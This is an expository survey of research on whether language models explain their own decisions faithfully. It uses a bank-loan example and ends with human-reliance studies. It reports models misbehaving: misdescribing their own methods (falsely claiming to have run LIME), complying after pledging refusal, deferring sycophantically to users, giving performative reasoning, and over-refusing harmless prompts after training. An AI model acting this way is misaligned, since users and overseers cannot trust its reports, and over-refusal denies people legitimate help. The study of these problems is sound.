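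In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) replaced the templates with general rules that add or remove "not", swap adjectives for their opposites, or swap in an unrelated noun. On a different model, WT5-base, their search found a contradiction for 12.88% of e-SNLI test cases, compared with 2.19% for the older search, and took 40 minutes instead of 10 days. A contradiction rate therefore depends on the search as well as the model, and a low rate may just mean that the search missed contradictions.

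They also conclude that better-rated explanations aren't necessarily more consistent. On common-sense questions, the better-rated model contradicted itself more often, but on e-SNLI the better-rated model did so less often.

Adding looked-up facts to the input, such as "a dirt bike is a motorcycle", prevented 58% of the contradictions the search had found. But new ones appeared, and for WT5-base on e-SNLI the share of test cases with a contradiction fell only from 12.88% to 11.45%.

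### Opposite questions with the same answer

Newer models contradict themselves without any adversarial search. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the river, it usually said no again, this time arguing that the comparison makes no sense across continents.

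A pair of questions was flagged only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or no. These strict criteria leave out occasional slips. Across the 15 models tested, all now old, the share of pairs flagged ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o mini.

Reversing a question might also change which facts the model recalls, so each explanation could be faithful to its own run. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the contradictions, partly because the models' internal values already carried some information about the lean before the reasoning began. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

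### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models' correct answers for eight rounds with replies such as "Are you sure?". When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, its reasoning still reached the right one about half the time. With separate reasoning turned off, this mismatch occurred in only 13% to 15% of switches, although the model switched to wrong answers more than twice as often.

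Li and colleagues found that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer was a useful warning, but it didn't show how to fix the answer. When they changed answers to match the reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on one set of questions and 1.7 on another. After repeated challenges, the reasoning text contained both the user's wrong option and the right one, and the rewritten answer often picked up the wrong one.

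In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the visible reasoning didn't lead to the returned number in 434 of 697 wrong answers. Some of those texts broke off early or contained no arithmetic, so they neither supported nor contradicted the answer. Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary could contradict the answer even if the full text doesn't.

### Claims that behaviour contradicts

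In an example from *Self-CTRL*, Llama 3.1 8B stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

Asking an AI agent to promise compliance is a poor way to find such cases. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents said in every run that they were strongly committed to complying, then broke that commitment under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the agents gave this assurance every time, it couldn't be used to tell which runs would fail.

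Models also generate false descriptions of how they produce explanations. When Teofili and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 how it had calculated its attributions, it usually answered that it had run LIME and gave the formulas. LIME would have required many runs on altered records, and several replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a rule of thumb and answered that it had not run the full algorithm.

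### What consistency can and cannot establish

Camburu and colleagues argue that if a model's explanations contradict each other, an explanation is misleading, a decision is faulty, or both. Suppose a model answers that a picture contains an animal "because there is a dog", then answers that it contains no husky "because there is no dog". Both explanations could be faithful if the model detected the dog only while answering the first question, so contradictory claims about the input don't show what went wrong. Contradictory claims about what a fixed model would do are easier to interpret, because at least one must be false.

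Consistency is much weaker evidence. The bank's model could give applicants 000, 100 and 010 the explanation that a stable job would have got them the loan, in every wording and on every run. The replies would never conflict, but the claim is true only for 010. Likewise, a model that sorts points on a line in exactly the reverse order produces no contradictions.

Blandfort and Pawar found this pattern in real models, whose predictions about their own behaviour were stable when repeated but almost unrelated to what they did. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject.

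Contradiction checks miss many unfaithful explanations because those explanations contain no contradictions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined about 168,000 reasoning steps that didn't match a signal of the model's internal answer. The most common type, at 58%, was a plausible step written after the model had apparently settled on its answer. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

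### Keeping the explanations that agree

A bank can filter explanations without changing the model. One filter samples several explanations and keeps the reason most of them give. This removes rare mistakes but reinforces common ones. If the model gives applicant 100 the false job reason 70% of the time, a majority vote over five independent samples selects that reason 84% of the time.

Agreement between explanations is more useful for choosing which features to test. Teofili and colleagues' method, ELLMER, keeps the features that a model lists most often across three different prompts. A conventional explanation method then tests changes to those features on the model. At the level of whole fields, 63% to 81% of the models' own counterfactuals were valid, compared with 100% for the best version of ELLMER. ELLMER's counterfactuals were valid because of this testing, and it used far fewer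 tokens than a full search.

### Building the text from checked facts

The bank can also restrict what the text may contain. For applicant 100, a program could first record that debt lowers her score by 0.5 and the job lowers it by 0.2 compared with 111, that the model approves 110, and that it refuses 101. A template or a language model then turns these facts into sentences, and an inference model rejects any sentence that the facts don't imply.

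All explanations should use the same reference applicant. Otherwise, one letter could truthfully tell an applicant that debt lowered her score by 0.5 and another that it had no effect, since her debt's attribution is zero when the reference is 000. This filter prevents the text from adding errors, but it can't correct for a bad choice of reference or an unmeasured cause.

### Running each counterfactual before showing it

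Mayne and colleagues found that models asked for the smallest change usually suggest one that fails, so the bank should test every suggestion in a fresh context before showing it. In their income test, 36% of suggestions were valid. At that rate, five independent tries would produce at least one valid suggestion about 89% of the time (1 − 0.64⁵).

Real tries aren't independent, because they come from the same model and tend to contain the same errors about where its decision changes. Tries also succeed more often for some applicants than for others. Suppose each try works 60% of the time for half of the applicants and 12% of the time for the rest. The average is still 36%, but at least one of five tries now succeeds for only 73% of applicants. If every try works for 36% of applicants and no try works for the others, four extra tries add nothing.

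Telling the model which suggestions failed and asking for a larger change may help more than repeating the prompt. A larger change can include unnecessary steps, so the bank should then undo each step in turn and check whether the model still approves the applicant. If the model suggests 111 to applicant 100, undoing the job change gives 110, which the model still approves, so the applicant only needs to lower their debt.

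If nothing passes, the bank can use one of the search methods described earlier. It should also keep a record of the rejected suggestions. Applicants see only the ones that passed, so without that record the model would appear much better at explaining its own decisions than it is.

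## Training a model to explain itself consistently

Filtering keeps bad explanations from reaching applicants, but the bank's model still produces them. Training can change the model itself, but it requires a training signal. Nobody has ground-truth labels for faithful explanations, so researchers use substitutes, and the choice of substitute largely determines what the model learns.

### Consistent text written by other models

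*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes Llama 2 13B on explanations that agree across related questions. In the paper's example of inconsistency, a model says that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, but then answers that penguins can't. For the training data, GPT-4 read a question with its explanation and wrote follow-up questions whose answers should follow from the explanation. Claude 2 then answered them, with instructions to stay consistent with the explanation.

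They measured how often the model's answers to follow-up questions matched what a reader of its explanation would expect. On the four datasets used for training, the match rate rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on average, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, a relative gain of 4.5%. Average accuracy also rose, but accuracy fell on three of the seven datasets. When Llama itself wrote all the training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

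This method can train a model to change its answers to fit a false explanation. In the bird example, the "consistent" training answer is that penguins can fly. The same could happen at the bank. If the model falsely explains that it refused applicant 100 because of "no stable job", training for consistency would push it to approve applicant 101. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the explanation stayed essentially the same after training, while the answers to related questions changed.

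### Attributions turned into explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built training data from the model's own behaviour. They used occlusion to find the word that most affected each answer, then used that word to write explanations in three styles. If the model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative mainly because of "hate", the attribution is "hate", the redaction is the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual is "I love waking up early". An explanation passes if the edit it implies changes the model's answer in a fresh session.

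This table shows the pass rates for Tulu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, before and after training on each style and task.

| Style | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

With results from a 7B model included, the pass rate rose in 15 of 18 combinations. Training on the tasks' correct answers mostly didn't help, so the gains came from the explanations.

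The rates are still low, partly because changing one word is often not enough to change an answer. Only 30.4% of the attributions in the 13B model's training examples for sentiment passed the test, so a trained model that scored 25.5% had learned most of what it could from those examples. The loan model has the same limit, because applicant 000 needs two changes and an explanation that names only one entry cannot pass.

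The gains transferred between styles. A model trained only to name words in tweets also got better at blanking them out and at writing counterfactuals, although those styles require a whole sentence that reverses the answer. Transfer between tasks was weaker. Learning to name words in tweets raised the pass rate by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics, while the other two styles showed little reliable transfer. The trained model adapted its vocabulary to the task, often naming "hate" and "love" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised list of emotional words.

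### Training on a reader's predictions

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a chain of thought if it helps another model, the simulator, predict what the first model would do on a changed input. Suppose some applications carry a note that the branch manager favours refusal. The bank's model refuses 110 with the note and approves her without it, but it refuses 100 either way. Training would work like this:

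1. Pair each input with a changed version. For cues, the changed version is the same application without the note. For more general training, a language model writes a related question, for instance by swapping "most" for "least".
2. Run the model on both versions, with a chain of thought.
3. Give the simulator the original input, the chain of thought and the answer, and have it predict the answer to the changed version. If the chain for 110 blames only the lack of a stable job, the simulator wrongly predicts a refusal without the note. If the chain for 100 blames the note, the simulator wrongly predicts an approval.
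4. Have the model rewrite each chain that failed, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to produce the successful chains and avoid the failed ones, then repeat the whole process for up to six rounds.

The loss for the last step is

−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are a successful and a failed chain, and y⁺ and y⁻ are their answers. The weight R depends on whether the chain helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone, and ε is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero. Hase and Potts also train on the model's existing outputs for the changed inputs, which helps keep its answers stable.

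For cues, they report the G-mean,

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator labels as influenced, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels as uninfluenced. A model that attributes every answer to the cue has a specificity of zero, so its score is zero.

Hase and Potts report gains of 35 points for cues and 2 points for general questions. The detailed results use G-mean for cues and accuracy for general questions, so the two figures aren't on the same scale, but the difference is still large. On sentence pairs, training raised gpt-oss-120b's recall for cues from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On general questions, scores on two of the four main datasets improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative.

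In one example, a user says she ate her husband's doughnut, asks if that was wrong, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion in its reasoning but justified agreeing with her by calling the offence minor, without admitting that her opinion had influenced it. After training, it first argued that she was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The training rewards admitting the influence, so a model can score perfectly and still defer to the user.

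Rewriting the failed chains reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning alone, which samples many outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, took more than ten hours. Rewriting also did better on new cues (81% against about 67%) and didn't make the chains longer.

The method largely failed on cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation badly. Each question had just two options, so evidence against one was also evidence for the other. If the model had learned to report whatever changed its answer in general, this difference in wording should have mattered much less.

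### Rewarding agreement between statements and behaviour

A chain of thought concerns one decision, but the bank may also want the model to state its general policy. *Self-CTRL* trains a model on pairs of prompts, one asking how it handles a type of request and the other making such a request. The model answers each without seeing its answer to the other, and a scoring rule or a judge rates how well the two answers agree. The loss is

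λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Training changes the model's descriptions of itself when λ = 0, its behavior when λ = 1, and both when λ = 0.5.

The cleanest test used 100 imaginary coins with different chances of landing heads. The model first learned to produce realistic flips for all 100, but learned to state the chance of heads for only 50. For another 40, the researchers then rewarded it for stating a chance that matched its own flips. They left the last ten out of this training. On those ten, the R² between the stated chance and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model taught the true chances of the other 90 coins scored about the same (0.62).

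The other test was about refusing harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B wrote rules for how it handled ten categories of request, and a language model playing a panel of judges rated whether its responses followed them. The table gives the normalised simulatability gain, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader. In a separate test, Gemini used the rules to write requests that Llama should refuse, and the next column shows how often Llama refused them. The last column shows how often harmful requests from a standard test succeeded.

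| What training changed | Gain | Refused as predicted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% | fell, but by less than below |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |

Behaviour training also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1% to 10%. *Self-CTRL* calls this shift small, but refusing one harmless request in ten would annoy many users.

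### Which of the two should change?

Suppose the bank's model's explanation is that it approves everyone with a stable job, but it refuses applicant 101, who has one. Explanation training would replace that explanation with a true one, such as that low debt is also necessary. Behaviour training would instead make the model approve her. The original explanation would then be closer to the truth, but the bank would have a new lending policy based on a false statement. It would also still owe a correct explanation to everyone it refused under the old policy.

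If a model says it refuses harmful requests but complies with them, it is usually better to change the behaviour than the explanation. Training only the explanation could make the model accurately report that it sometimes helps with attacks. An auditor would want to know that, but the model would still be helping. The choice therefore depends on whether anyone has a good reason to want the stated rule, beyond the model having stated it.

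A model could also easily achieve agreement in a useless way, by refusing every request and saying that it does. Models often drifted towards the rule "be safe", which is too vague to predict anything. To prevent this, the researchers penalised unnecessary refusals and gave the judges conflicting ethical views, so that they would disagree about a vague rule. The training data also needs both requests that the rule allows and requests that it forbids. Qwen3-8B refused too few requests to show whether its stated limits were accurate.

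### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model on descriptions of its own behaviour has an awkward side effect. The training can change the behaviour, which makes the descriptions out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this matters less than one might expect. They trained models to answer how their decision would change if a cue were removed, by minimising

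E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

The first term trains the explanations. In it, q is the question about the cue and e is the correct answer for the original model. The second term, the regulariser, penalises the model for behaving differently from the original. In it, p₀ and p are the original and current models' probabilities for a response y to an ordinary input x.

Training still changes some of the model's behaviour. Suppose the original model refuses 110 because of the manager's note, so the training data contains "without the note, the decision would change to approve". By the end of training, the model approves her even with the note. If it repeats the explanation it was trained on, that explanation is now false.

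Guo and colleagues looked at held-out cases like this one, where the correct explanation differs between the original and current models. Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour rather than the original model's 79% of the time on exam questions with a hint, 82% on judgements of people's conduct, and 63% on refusals that depended on the user's stated role. They call this introspective coupling. Without the regulariser, the models described the original model's behaviour better than their own.

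They also looked for a cause inside the network, using activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one input with the value from another. In the loan formula, we could run applicant 110 with the product IL from applicant 100, which would lower her score from 0.7 to 0.4 and turn the approval into a refusal. If a language model uses the same internal values to decide and to explain, patches that shift its decision should shift its explanation too. Across patching positions, the effects on the decision and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the regularised model and 0.53 in the unregularised one. Both prompts contain the same question, so some correlation is expected anyway, and the difference between the two models is better evidence than the 0.89 alone.

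Coupling seems to require training explanations that are mostly right about the current model. When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the explanations wrong at every step, coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct and collapsed at 60%. But they also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's own in only 53% of cases, and the trained Qwen still described itself better than it described either original model, possibly because the deliberate errors were random while Llama's explanations followed a pattern. Experiments with different learning rates also suggested that agreement isn't the only factor.

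The explanations changed along with the model during later training, which is the most useful result for a developer. In one test, the model learned answers to made-up nonsense questions while learning to explain only its answers to real ones. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to those nonsense questions and 79.8% of its answers to new ones. A bank that regularly updates its model might therefore not need new explanations each time. However, each model handled only one type of cue, and every question specified which cue to consider.

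### Training on experiments from real conversations

CHIVE, the pipeline that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and tests its causes, supplies much more varied training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no to claims that a particular edit would change their behaviour, using about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model had investigated itself, so it couldn't simply have learned from a stronger investigator.

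Training made both models much better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, including ones based on a different source of conversations. They also improved on planted cues, which the training had not targeted. On the new investigations, their AUROC was within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations, so the trained models were not clearly better than a good outside observer.

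Training the same models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. On planted cues, the larger model became more accurate at attributing its answer to the cue, rising from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The training data may partly explain this. The yes-or-no labels came from rerunning the model, but the training explanations were an investigator's conclusions, which Karvonen and colleagues don't treat as ground truth.

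### Explaining internal computations

Interpretability methods can also supply the training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question: what a feature inside the network represents, how patching an activation would change the output, and how removing a hint from the input would change it. The table shows how often the models' answers to the last two kinds were fully correct for questions about Qwen3-8B.

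| Model giving the explanation | Patched activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, but in their results for features, a closely related model apparently does just as well. When the questions were about features of Llama 3.1 8B, a judge gave that model's descriptions 76.2 out of 100, those of its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, 77.0, and those of Qwen3-8B 70.3. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internal values, whether or not the model is explaining itself.

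The result also conflicts directly with that of Karvonen and colleagues, who used the same two models and found no advantage. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that their more varied questions would require more training data for it to appear.

When trained to explain itself, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training features, which matters because labelling features is expensive. But its explanations are always about the model as it was before this training. Li and colleagues warn that people may trust such explanations too much, and that a model that better understands its own workings could be better at deception. They recommend checking the explanations against experiments whenever the stakes are high.

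### Rewarding a saliency map

The same idea works for pictures. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained models that answer questions about images. People had drawn boxes around the parts of each image that mattered for the question, and the model earned a reward of

saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image

on top of rewards for a correct answer and the right format. The saliency map traces the direct contribution of each image patch to the answer by way of the written reasoning. It takes almost no extra computation, so it is practical to calculate during training.

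Training with the saliency reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of saliency inside the boxes from 19.3% to 30.1% on test images. Similar training without the reward reached 25.3%. The reward also improved average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5%, so concentrating saliency inside the boxes seems to have helped the model answer correctly.

However, the boxes record what people consider relevant, so the model is rewarded for plausible maps. If it relies on a hospital's watermark outside the box, the reward might teach it to use the lesion instead. The reward might also teach it to keep using the watermark through indirect routes in the network that the map doesn't show. Gong and colleagues' maps did well in deletion and insertion tests on an original 3-billion-weight model. Those tests need repeating on the trained model, because a change can raise the reward while making the map less faithful.

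### Learning only the format of the test

A model can learn to pass one type of test without learning to explain itself. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and general questions and had to train a separate model for each. Testing on new examples, or even new cues of the same type, wouldn't have revealed this lack of transfer.

A better check is to hold out an entire kind of question, as Karvonen and colleagues did with planted cues. The bank could train on edits to debt and job, then test on edits to income, on notes with arguments against refusal, and on questions applicants write in their own words.

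### Claiming an influence that was absent

A model rewarded only for admitting influences may start to admit them even when there were none. Cases where the cue made no difference, such as applicant 100 with the manager's note, can test for this. Karvonen and colleagues used cues that pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The table shows how often each model said that removing the cue would change its answer.

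| Model | User's opinion, no effect | User's opinion, real effect | Exam cue, no effect | Exam cue, real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 9% | 82% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before | 0% | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after | 0% | 11% | 1% | 45% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said that the cue had influenced its answer, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only admissions. Even after training, it wrongly claimed an influence in about half of the exam questions where the cue had no effect. The larger model, by contrast, still denied most real influences.

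### Changing the decisions by accident

Explanation training can also change the model's decisions. Hase and Potts report that accuracy usually moved by only 1 to 2 percentage points, but many individual decisions can change even when average accuracy barely does. The bank should therefore compare the old and new models' decisions on each application in the same held-out set. It should also score the explanations against the new model's behaviour, since the old labels may no longer be right.

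Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent drift by applying a KL penalty to 1% of the training samples. Qwen3-8B's behaviour in ordinary conversations then barely changed, about as much as it would from compressing a model's weights to 4 bits. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions about itself, but it would let a developer add explanation training at the end without disturbing everything else the model had learned.

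### Optimising a score that is only a proxy

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) shows that training can raise an explanation's consistency score much more than its faithfulness. The score measures how strongly an explanation supports the model's answer, and the training uses pairs of explanations to make the model prefer the one with the higher score. Across three model families, the score rose by 43% to 292%, but faithfulness improved by at most 9.7%. For example, an explanation of why lenders want borrowers with stable jobs can strongly support the refusal of applicant 100 without giving the model's reason for it.

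In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues use a score more closely tied to the decision, which compares the features that drive an answer with those its explanation emphasises. They found that the standard version of the score barely distinguished between explanations, so they trained on their own version. The match improved significantly, even on data from other domains. As with CC-SHAP, though, an explanation can depend on the right features and still describe their effect incorrectly.

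The held-out check for a proxy is a measure that training didn't reward, preferably one based on rerunning the model. The bank would give readers the new explanation for applicant 100 and ask them to predict the model's decisions on 110 and 101. If the training score has risen but readers still get these wrong, the explanations haven't become more faithful.

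## Testing explanations on the people who use them

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still lead its reader to a worse decision. Suppose a loan officer at the bank sees the model's recommendation for each application and can accept or reject it. The bank hopes explanations will help her catch the model's mistakes, but that depends on how she reacts to them, so the bank has to test them on loan officers. Deciding whether to accept a recommendation is a different task from predicting the model's output, which an earlier section covered.

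Researchers use "reliance" to mean people's acceptance of a model's answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting wrong answers and under-reliance as rejecting right ones.

### Higher acceptance with fewer correct decisions

Suppose loan officers approve or refuse 100 applications, and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them. Because there are only two options, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

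| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 17 |
| All answers accepted | 78 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 12 = 82 | 78 + 3 = 81 |

With the explanations, the officers gained eight correct decisions by trusting the model when it was right and lost nine by trusting it when it was wrong, so they made one fewer correct decision overall. They could have got 80 right by accepting all the model's recommendations without reading them. If the bank measured only acceptance, the explanations would look like a great success, because the officers accepted more of the model's recommendations.

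The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the officers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanations would raise their accuracy from 86% to 93% with a model that was right 95% of the time, but lower it from 74% to 56% with a model that was right half the time. The explanations are equally bad at exposing mistakes in all these cases, so a test should report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers as well as overall accuracy.

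### Designing the test

The bank first has to choose which decision to improve. A loan officer decides whether to accept a recommendation, while applicant 100 decides what to change before she reapplies. An explanation that helps one may be useless to the other. For loan officers, the bank can test explanations on old applications where it knows whether the borrower repaid, but it has no repayment records for people it refused.

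It should then randomly assign officers to see either the model's answer alone or the same answer with an explanation. If the comparison group had no model, the explanations would get credit for any benefit from the answers. This flaw is common in medical research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports positive effects on diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies, but many of them compared doctors' accuracy before and after they got the whole system.

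The test must also be hard enough that participants make mistakes. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with an AI system that was either more or less reliable. Even with the less reliable version, they were right 95.5% of the time, which left little room for any explanation to improve their accuracy.

Detecting small effects requires many participants. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested 240 people and could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 percentage points or more.

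Officers can also record their own decision before they see the model's. This shows whether the model changed their minds or they would have agreed with it anyway, though committing to an answer first might make them more reluctant to change it. Questions about trust and satisfaction are worth asking, but the bank should report the answers separately from accuracy.

### A small average effect

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). Many later experiments found the same, but some found that explanations help.

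In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations across about 7,700 participants. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, that would be about one point. Compared with no help, the AI's answer and explanation together improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the answer.

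Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk.

Mishra and colleagues show how accuracy can rise slightly without people getting better at spotting errors. Their participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three points, mainly because most of the advice was right. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by accepting all the advice.

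### Explanations written by language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct overall |
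|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both kinds of answer. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

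Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the questions they answered may have been easier. Still, if a bank's filter rewrites contradictory explanations without correcting the decision, it may remove a useful warning.

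Palod and colleagues asked 125 people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems that most participants couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong ones from 54% to 58%. Arguments both for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%.

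The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the model's full reasoning text were just as accurate overall (60.4%). Compared with people who saw only the answer, who were the least accurate (53.8%), they accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

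### Doctors and medical students

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Each participant read 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Across all cases, participants were similarly accurate in the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both.

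Three radiologists also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Written explanations did the most harm when they contained mostly correct information but the AI's diagnosis was wrong. In these cases, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. So checking the facts in an explanation isn't enough to make it safe, because true statements about a scan can support a wrong diagnosis.

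Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answers with sources and revised their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. Nobody saw the model's answer without sources, so the study can't show that the citations caused these differences. Physicians who already found an answer convincing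 may have been more likely to think the sources supported it.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* is more positive, finding that explanations often lowered clinicians' trust in error-prone systems, though they occasionally made clinicians accept more wrong recommendations.

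Asking people to do more than read explanations may help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. These gains may have come more from the reflection than from the explanations.

### Does the form of the explanation matter?

Haag found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, compared with showing only the AI's answer. Only the benefit for attributions was statistically significant, and the differences between the three could be due to chance. These studies measured whether people classified cases correctly, so they provide little evidence about whether counterfactuals help applicants learn what to change.

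There is less evidence about rules. Haag grouped anchors with counterfactuals, so there is no separate result for anchors. Chu and colleagues compared decision trees with flowcharts, tables and highlighted text. The decision trees took the least mental effort, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy.

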